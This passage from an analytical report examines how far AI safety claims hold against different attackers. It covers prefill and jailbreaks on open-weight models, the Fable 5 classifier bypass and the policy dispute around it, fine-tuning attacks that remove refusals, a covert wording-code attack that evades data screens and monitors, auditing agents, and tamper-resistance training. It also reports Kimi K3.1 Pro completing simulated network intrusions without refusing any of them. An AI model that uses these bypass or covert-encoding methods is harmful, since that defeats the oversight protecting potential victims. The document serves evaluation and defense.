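The main obstacle is the model's size. The page lists 2.8 trillion parameters in an 8-bit format, which implies about 2.8 terabytes for the parameters alone, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in memory. Many attackers would need to rent hardware or find a company that hosts the model. A host may run its own filters and may or may not allow prefill, so a general claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro has to cover the least careful host as well as Moonshot.

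The developer of an open-weight model should therefore assume by default that an attacker can prefill the model's answers. A refusal rate for direct requests still describes what ordinary users of Moonshot's apps will see, but it is very weak evidence of what a determined person could get from a private copy.

### A model that refused nothing

AISI tested how well the model could break into computer networks. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, when it was at the frontier of closed models.

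*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for each range. On the first, a small corporate network with basic protections, the agent starts inside and must complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, the agent starts outside with no login details. Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. Neither model broke into the third network, which has no known weaknesses, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke in on every completed run.

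There were too few attempts for the small differences between Kimi and Mythos 5 to be meaningful. The ranges were easier than many real networks because no defenders were watching and the agent was not penalized for setting off alerts.

AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, which an ordinary customer can't do, and ran Kimi as Moonshot supplied it through the API. The matching results therefore show similar skill, but not what a customer could achieve with Mythos 5's safeguards on. AISI used no jailbreak, prefill or retraining on Kimi, and the model refused none of the tasks, so an attacker with a plain API account and similar software could expect similar results.

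Each successful Kimi run cost around $42 in API fees, but an attacker also pays for failed runs. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each break-in would cost about $140 at a success rate of 3 in 10, or $420 at a rate of 1 in 10. Either amount is small compared with the cost of hiring a skilled person to do the same work.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused 99.7 per cent of FAR.AI's direct requests and none of AISI's tasks, most likely because the two organisations asked for different things. FAR.AI's requests asked for harmful help outright. AISI's agent had to carry out a long series of technical steps on a simulated network, and much of that work resembles legitimate security testing. Moonshot's refusal training may not have covered it. An earlier evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart supports this explanation. NIST, the US standards agency that published the evaluation, noted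 that the safeguards of Kimi K3 "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development".

In that earlier evaluation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in an older simulated network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* quotes the agencies' conclusion that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone gave it a first foothold. The step counts of K3 and K3.1 Pro are not comparable because the networks differ, but comparing each with closed models gives some idea of how far the skill had grown. K3 was well behind the best closed models of its day, while K3.1 Pro equals one that was about four and a half months old.

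None of this directly refutes Moonshot's claim about its training data. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill Moonshot measured, and it ran only the released version, so its results can't show what effect the cuts had. But the results do show that a company would be wrong to conclude from the cuts that attackers will get little from K3.1 Pro, at least if its network is small and unmonitored.

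### How to report an attack

FAR.AI had published a good example of how to describe the attacker several months earlier. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, through DeepSeek's official API. The model blocked every direct harmful request. The researchers then tried three attacks and gave the access, time and success rate for each:

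| Attack | Access needed | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak already public for an earlier DeepSeek model | User's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | User's message and system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first row shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's problem goes well beyond prefill. If DeepSeek removed prefill and locked the system prompt, an attacker who can only type a message would still succeed every time. If the researchers had reported only the prefill result, DeepSeek could have replied that ordinary chat users can't use prefill.

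The prefill attack required the most access and time but did slightly worse than the public jailbreak, which an attacker with prefill access could also use.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its usual performance in biology, chemistry and coding. On cyber tasks, AISI rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro as comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

Nobody can patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so Struppek and colleagues blame part of the problem on open weights. But the test ran on DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked a jailbreak already circulating on social media. The 100 per cent in the first row therefore reflects a failure by the host as well as a weakness in the model.

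The report omits how many requests the researchers used, how many attempts they allowed for each, and who judged the answers. The 15-minute figure excludes the time the inventor spent on the jailbreak. That is reasonable for a later attacker who copies it, but not for the first. The summary refers to "low-skill attackers", although specialists carried out the attacks. Even so, readers can work out which attackers the result covers from the three short entries for each attack, and any developer could publish the same three.

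### A true version of the claim

"The model refuses harmful requests" is false for Kimi K3.1 Pro, although Moonshot could point to a refusal rate of 99.7 per cent in support of it. To make the sentence true, one has to say what the person asked for, which parts of the text that person controlled, and who ran the tests. One has to add the agent tasks separately, because the refusal rate for direct questions does not carry over to them. A version that fits the evidence would be:

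In FAR.AI's November 2026 tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3 per cent of direct requests about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats when the requester used no jailbreak and wrote no part of the answer. It helped with up to 99.4 per cent when the requester wrote the opening of the answer, which anyone running a downloaded copy can do. When AISI tested the model as an agent through Moonshot's API, it did not refuse any of the simulated network attacks.

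## One model, two groups of users: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two customers who send the same prompt to the same model can get different answers, because the host can run different safeguards for each. On June 9, 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. At launch, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

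On Fable 5, classifiers (separate, smaller AI systems) look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. A flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user about the switch. At launch, fewer than 5 per cent of sessions included a switch. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders, got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones.

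Neither group can change the model's weights or read its activations. Anthropic runs different system-level safeguards for the two groups, so anyone making a safety claim about the model has to state which group it covers.

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic expected motivated attackers, since anyone who profits from cyberattacks would value the model's skills, and it did not claim that they would always fail. It aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. It began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help with detection.

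Participants in an external bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of testing. Anthropic published a chart in which Fable 5 makes no progress on hacking tasks, but noted that nobody in that test had tried to evade the safeguards.

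### From release to restriction and back

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the workaround with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

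At 1 p.m. the next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. That afternoon a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign staff, as the company noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

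The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. That figure is for one known technique, and an attacker who adapts it to the new classifier may succeed more often. According to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity.

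### What the jailbreak obtained

Lutnick gave no details of the threat in his letter, so most of what is public about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic or from people close to one side. Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused an explicit request for a security review but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. Moussouris considers all of this routine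 defensive work.

The government's side described something much larger. In the strongest version, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), the workaround opened "the full cyber abilities" of Mythos. Because the two products are the same model, any bypass of Fable 5's cyber classifiers does reach Mythos in one sense, but it doesn't necessarily let the attacker use all of the model's skills. For example, a method that gets repair work past the classifiers may fail with a request to break into a network.

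Anthropic's account also has a weak point. The company calls the behaviour a borderline case, meaning that it is unlikely to be dangerous but the classifiers block it as a precaution. Yet the rules Anthropic published for Fable 5 after the relaunch list exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should stop. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on demonstration exploit code. Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities in its June 12 statement, but also mentioned the exploit code in its June 30 account.

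### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic then tested whether the jailbreak had given an attacker anything new. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, at least eight, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the new classifier changes little for this attacker, because Fable 5 now passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities unless its own safeguards block it.

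This is good evidence that Amazon's results added little to what attackers already had, but weaker evidence about the technique. Testing on known and planted flaws lets researchers check a model's answers, but it can't show whether the technique would uncover flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but it describes no test on harder code.

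Officials instead compared whole models. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That may be true of the models' full capabilities, but it does not address Anthropic's point about what the jailbreak produced.

### Whether a bypass is serious in itself

The government can argue that the jailbreak is serious even if Anthropic is right about what it obtained and what weaker models can do. David Sacks, a White House adviser, noted that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). On this view, any hole in the safeguards matters, whatever the first people to find it obtained.

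Anthropic measured seriousness by the help that a jailbreak adds. Let R₁ be an attacker's chance of causing a given harm with the jailbreak and every other available tool, and R₀ the chance with the other tools alone. The help added is

R₁ − R₀,

which is close to zero if other public models can do the same job. Anthropic also argued that every provider's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

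The difference R₁ − R₀ is the right measure of harm from a jailbreak that someone has already found. Sacks's argument makes more sense as a worry about jailbreaks not yet found, because a jailbreak found within days may be a sign that broader ones exist. How much it should change someone's estimate of that risk depends on what they expected. Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would probably always be possible, so a narrow one should not have changed its estimate much. Officials who expected the safeguards to hold had more reason to change theirs. Fable 5's clean result in FAR.AI's later tests gives some reassurance, but only about fixed attacks.

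Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports a more practical reason for the restriction from one official, who said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. This argument requires only a real chance that someone would find a worse jailbreak in the meantime. It is more persuasive than the rule that any bypass justifies a recall, because no current model could meet that standard. The government did not hold to that rule, since it lifted the controls while Anthropic was still saying that people would find more jailbreaks.

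The two sides also dispute how Anthropic behaved. Sacks says its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused and that officials gave no details in their first call. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official complains that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly that a jailbreak could happen, and it maintains that the government explicitly approved the release. Both sides accept that Anthropic knew of the risk, so here they disagree about how much risk was acceptable.

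### Two different attackers

The jailbreak is a poor explanation for why the order restricted access by nationality, because Amazon's method needed only prompts, which an American criminal can send as easily as a foreign one. The jailbreak also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose cyber users already worked without the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

A separate concern, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, explains both features better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because of this suspicion. Such a group would need only a way into the restricted version, not a jailbreak. Nobody has publicly confirmed the suspicion, and Anthropic says officials did not raise it when they discussed the jailbreak.

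Anthropic was therefore defending a claim about members of the public who send prompts under monitoring and could use other models instead. At least some officials seem to have been worried about a foreign state using a trusted organisation's access. Evidence that Amazon's jailbreak was narrow could not have reassured them about that.

### Rating a jailbreak

The dispute showed that developers and governments had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). It runs from CJS-0, for purely informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

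A grader scores the jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of target or task it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The total sets a minimum level, which the grader can raise but not lower. But if the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

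Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's jailbreak at that lowest level, so the draft builds the company's side of the argument into the definition of severity. Under this definition, a rating can also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

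None of the four scores records the access an attacker needs. A jailbreak that works in a chat window could get the same rating as one that requires control of the system prompt, although fewer people can use the second. The effort score does not capture this difference, because an attacker may have the instructions and the skill but not the necessary interface. The scale also does not record which group of users can carry out the attack. This omission is surprising, since Anthropic says that whether high-risk security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation.

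In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, proposed a rating system for AI jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The headline of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, but not access. CVSS does record access, including whether an attacker can attack over a network and what privileges they need. The White House finalised its own framework for testing models in August but had not published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

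### What vetting assumes

With the cyber safeguards lifted, the safety of Mythos 5 depends heavily on who can use it. A vetted-user programme relies on the host to verify applicants' identities and judge whom to trust. It also relies on members' staff and contractors not to share or misuse their access, and on nobody stealing a login. OpenAI was piloting a similar programme by April, according to Boston Global Forum's *Anthropic and OpenAI Signal an AIWS Need for Trust Infrastructure in Cybersecurity* (2026).

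These assumptions become riskier as a programme grows. Glasswing began in April with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more. The administration later approved another 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50, according to Herrera and Nolan. If each organisation independently had a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent for the first 12 partners (1 − 0.99^12) and about 88 per cent for about 210 organisations (1 − 0.99^210).

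The host and the government may also disagree about whom to trust. Officials suspected one of the later additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, a source close to Anthropic said. The company named in some news accounts denies any link.

Outsiders appear to have gained access to an earlier restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports this, citing documents and an unnamed source, who said that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

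Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity. The case is well supported, but Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

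Someone who wants this model's hacking skills can therefore attack Fable 5's safeguards or try to get access to Mythos 5, and will probably choose whichever is easier. The 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing covered only the first route.

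## Customers who can train a hosted model: fine-tuning services

Customers of a fine-tuning service can change the model itself, unlike the Claude customers in the previous section. Businesses use these services to teach a model a house style or a narrow task. A malicious customer can use one to train away refusals, and any refusal rate the developer measured beforehand then applies only to the original model.

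### From upload to use

OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. The customer writes a file of sample prompts with the desired answers, uploads it, chooses a base model and starts a job. Training takes minutes or hours and changes the weights to make the sample answers more likely. The customer then uses the tuned model through the ordinary API.

The host can intervene at each stage:

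| Stage | What could stop a malicious customer | Do the original model's safety tests still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading data | Identity checks and limits on who may train | Yes |
| Screening the data | A filter that rejects harmful examples | Yes |
| Training | Safety examples that the host adds to the data | Tests of refusals and jailbreaks do not, because the weights have changed |
| Testing the tuned model | A block on models that fail | The new tests replace the old ones, but only for the harms they cover |
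| Serving the tuned model | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring and bans | Tests of the filters apply in part, because the tuned model may write in ways the filters have never met |

Screening has to work for training files of very different sizes, because OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and Google Cloud accepts up to 10 million.

Being able to train a model may also help a customer attack it with prompts. Fine-tuning services report the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the sample answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that used these figures to improve prompt-injection attacks.

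### Four models before and after training

Removing a model's refusals can take very little training. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 examples, for less than $0.20, broke its safeguards.

FAR.AI later tested stronger models. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers tune. They also trained a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. Their attack combined harmful training examples with a jailbreak.

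Before training, the four models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a benchmark in which an AI grader rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Gemini had the highest score before training, at 6 per cent. After training, all four models scored above 80 per cent and rarely refused.

A high score doesn't prove that the answers would work. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93 per cent although it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. Murphy and colleagues therefore read answers from the version behind their main result and found them typically detailed.

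*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's published guide at the time, which said OpenAI would reject a dataset that "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". This wording allows some violating examples, and FAR.AI got past the screen by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones. The screen for Claude blocked FAR.AI's first mixture but not its second. Google's service did not block harmful data before training. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, says in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* that it added steps "to help detect and prevent harmful content". OpenAI and Microsoft were describing their procedures, and neither promised that these would stop a determined customer.

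Murphy and colleagues thought that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models. Their study is therefore strong evidence that hostile training removes refusals, but weaker evidence about what a careful host could prevent.

### What customers can still train

All three of those closed models are now old, and OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. Since July 2, 2026, only organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been able to start a new training job. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were due to shut down on October 23. The loss of o4-mini matters most, because OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists it as the only model that customers could train by grading its answers instead of supplying their own.

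OpenAI will shut down the tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants on January 14, 2027, eight days after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. Some customers may be able to keep a model running longer by paying for dedicated capacity. Microsoft's existing customers can continue to train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog.

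Google is still adding models that customers can tune. In late 2025, they could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer complained in the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that no model in the next series was available for tuning. Google Cloud's tuning instructions now use Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example, although Google's newest models are in the Gemini 4 series.

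The OpenAI and Google models named here are all at least a generation behind their makers' best. Hosts also fine-tune open-weight models. For example, Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers Llama 3.1. But a malicious customer could download an open-weight model and train it elsewhere with no checks. Someone who wants to retrain the most capable model possible would therefore probably choose an open-weight one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

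The hosts' checks differ. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft screens the data before training, then tests the tuned model in a simulated conversation. Both checks cover four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. Neither company has a separate category for chemical weapons, biological weapons or hacking, although OpenAI's "illicit" category covers instructions for illegal acts. Google Cloud's instructions include an optional evaluation after training, and their example measures fluency.

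Checks can also block honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a model for planning data analysis failed the safety test, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had changed its system to prevent this from happening again.

### The limits of screening single examples

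A data screen usually judges each example separately. Davies and colleagues call this a pointwise defence and argue that it cannot stop every malicious dataset. Their premises are that hosts allow some requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate or classify it, and that a model can word a harmless answer in several natural ways.

If both are true, a customer can train a model to use its choice of wording as a code. With k distinguishable wordings, one answer can carry

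log₂ k bits.

A choice among four wordings carries 2 bits, enough to indicate one of four options in a multiple-choice question about bombs. Each training example is a harmless exchange that an honest customer might have uploaded, so a filter that rejects it will also reject honest data. The harm comes from the link between questions and wordings, which can't be detected from a single example. For the same reason, a filter that checks conversations one at a time will miss the harm once the model is in use.

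Davies and colleagues tried two versions of this attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's data screen stopped neither. The tuned models correctly answered 98.4 per cent of 61 test questions about bombs and all 39 about copyright violation, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. The researchers then added two monitors of their own, one for breaches of OpenAI's rules and one for suspicious exchanges, but the attacks still obtained 82 to 100 per cent of the answers. Two earlier attacks that hid their content in codes obtained 34.4 per cent or less, because the monitor for suspicious exchanges flagged the odd text.

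Stricter rules for training data would not solve the problem. When the researchers trained only on common-sense questions, with no harmful text, the attacks still obtained between 69.2 and 96.7 per cent of the answers with both monitors running.

The experiments are narrower than the argument. Davies and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and took the correct answers from AI models that agreed with one another, so some of those answers may be wrong. Extending the attack to free text would require many queries for each answer, and they did not test this. They also doubt that their attack is the most practical one against a fine-tuning service.

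A host could reject the first premise and refuse every request that contains harmful text. It would then lose customers with good reasons to send such text, such as forum moderators who need to classify it. The other replies accept the premises and rely on something besides screening single examples:

- **Identity checks** do not depend on the data at all. They make it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, but they do nothing about a customer whom the host has no reason to suspect.
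- **Testing the trained model** can reveal a change that the data hides, provided that the tester asks in the right way. A plain harmful request may get a plain refusal from a model that has learned to answer in code.
- **Filters at use** would have stopped FAR.AI's attack, by its own account. To detect a code of this kind, a filter has to compare many conversations. Davies and colleagues made that harder by giving each option up to nine wordings, with little loss of accuracy.

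Combining defences helps, but the survey of fine-tuning security describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past four at once: data screening, added safety examples, a test of the tuned model and filters on its answers.

### An auditor that reads the whole job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent examine each fine-tuning job as a whole before the host releases the model. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data and question both the original model and the tuned one. If it finds a code in the data, it can write to the tuned model in that code. The agent then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

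The agent audited eight malicious models and five harmless ones, all trained through OpenAI's service, 20 times each. With all its tools and an alarm threshold of 9, it caught the malicious models in 90 of 160 audits (56.2 per cent) and raised a false alarm in 1 of 100 audits of the harmless ones.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because those 100 audits covered only five datasets, far fewer than a real service would handle. The detection rate also depends heavily on the threshold, and falls to 6.2 per cent if the host tolerates no false alarms. A second design caught 49.4 per cent of malicious jobs with no false alarms. It used only two of the tools, reading the training data and questioning the models, but combined ten audits and had another agent review them.

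Simpler checks caught far fewer malicious jobs. At the same 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a standard benchmark of harmful requests caught 19.4 per cent, and reading the training data alone caught 23.1 per cent. Many of the malicious models looked fairly safe until someone phrased a request in the way the attack required. A host's own safety test can therefore pass a dangerous model, and OpenAI's existing checks had let all eight through.

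Some alarms counted as false may have been partly correct. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful.

Egler and colleagues assume an attacker who uploads a dataset and then asks the tuned model for harmful help. The eight attacks came from earlier research, so nobody had designed them to beat this auditor. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed. The eight do not include the attack by Davies and colleagues, so the 56.2 per cent does not measure how well an auditor handles that attack.

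Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a host's 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. At these rates, the auditor would catch about 56 of them and wrongly flag about 999 benign jobs, so only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious. Staff would have to review the flagged jobs, or the host would turn away many honest customers.

An attacker could also try again. If each job had an independent 56.2 per cent chance of detection, the chance of getting at least one of three past the auditor would be

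1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82 per cent.

The auditor is therefore much more useful to a host that can recognise a banned customer who comes back.

Newer defences use the host's access to the model's internals. *CANARY* (2026) compares the activations of the original and tuned models, looking for safety-related changes that may not yet appear in the answers. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair module after the customer's training and switches it on only for queries that look malicious from the model's internals. *SLDR* substantially reduced harmful answers across four model architectures while preserving the skills gained from the customer's training. It depends on recognising malicious queries, which an attacker may be able to disguise.

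### Whether a refusal rate covers customers' versions

Suppose a developer sells fine-tuning for a model and reports in the system card that the model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests, a figure it measured on the original weights. Unless the card says otherwise, readers should assume that the figure does not cover versions that customers have fine-tuned.

Even honest customers can weaken a model's refusals by accident through ordinary training. Microsoft (2026) warns that alignment can be "more fragile than teams assume" once someone adapts a model.

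OpenAI's fine-tuning guide suggests that the original model's results don't carry over to a fine-tuned one, since it tells customers to "conduct your own evaluations of the fine-tuned model" even after OpenAI's safety test. Customers can use a tuned model only if it has passed that test, but the guide doesn't give the pass thresholds, so readers can't work out a refusal rate from a pass. OpenAI also saves usable copies of the model from the last three rounds of training, and the guide doesn't make clear whether OpenAI tests each copy separately.

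Microsoft's guide is easier to misread. A tuned model that passes the company's tests isn't necessarily as safe as its base model, even though the guide says Microsoft uses "the same approach to testing" for both. A model passes if its rate of harmful answers in the four categories is acceptable to Microsoft, and the guide doesn't say what rate that is. Microsoft keeps only the decision on whether the model can be deployed, so there is no figure to compare with the original model's.

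A developer could state in one sentence of the card that the refusal rate excludes fine-tuned versions. To cover them, the developer needs a separate claim about an attacker who can train the model, one that specifies who may open an account, how many training jobs they may run and which filters stay on afterwards.

Murphy and colleagues would go further and "treat each fine-tunable model as the most dangerous possible version of that model". They want developers to test what a model can do before training it to refuse, and to assume in risk assessments that it will help with any request. That assumption is sound for the weights but too pessimistic for a hosted service with good filters, because the customer's fine-tuned model still runs behind those filters.

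## Claims that safeguards survive tampering

A private copy of a model has no filters around it, only the safeguards that the developer trained into its weights. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make those safeguards hard to remove, and they often call the result "tamper-resistant". The term means little unless they also state what the attacker can change, how much training the attacker can do and how many times the attacker can try.

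### Two ways to tamper

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. An attacker with activation access can change these numbers at any layer, for example to suppress the signal that leads to a refusal. The weights stay the same, so the model returns to normal once the attacker stops.

An attacker can also change the weights, usually by fine-tuning. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights slightly. The attacker can adjust all the weights or use LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and needs fewer computing resources. Either way, the attacker gets a new model that they can keep or share.

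Most research on tamper resistance focuses on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 evaluation of three open-weight models, argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* supports this argument, reporting that attacks without training raised the success rate against defences designed to survive fine-tuning, from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent.

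### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to keep a model ignorant of weapons-related science even after an attacker retrains it. Their method, TAR, first scrambles the model's activations on such text. It then simulates attacks on the model. In each simulation, the software fine-tunes the model on the forbidden material for up to 64 steps, measures how much it has learned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would teach it less. The training minimises

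λ₁ × E[F(a(θ))] + λ₂ × G(θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, a(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack a, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. F is low if the attacked model still lacks the targeted knowledge, and G is low if the model still performs well on other subjects before any attack. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. TAR therefore trains against the average simulated attack, while a real attacker will look for the most effective attack.

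Tamirisa and colleagues clearly describe their attacker, who has unrestricted access to the weights and limited computing power, "such as fine-tuning for 500 steps", and does not use jailbreaks. They also assume the attacker won't use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into the original model, since someone with that much could train an unprotected model instead.

The TAR defence was tested with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that is closely related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Guessing scores 25 per cent. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 70.5 per cent. Across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model's post-attack score averaged 35.2 per cent, while models with four other defences averaged between 61.3 and 66 per cent. Even before any attack, TAR lowered the model's score on other subjects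 from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent.

### The same attacks with a different random seed

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original version claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and reported tests against 28 attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using the same kind of attacker, one who only fine-tunes.

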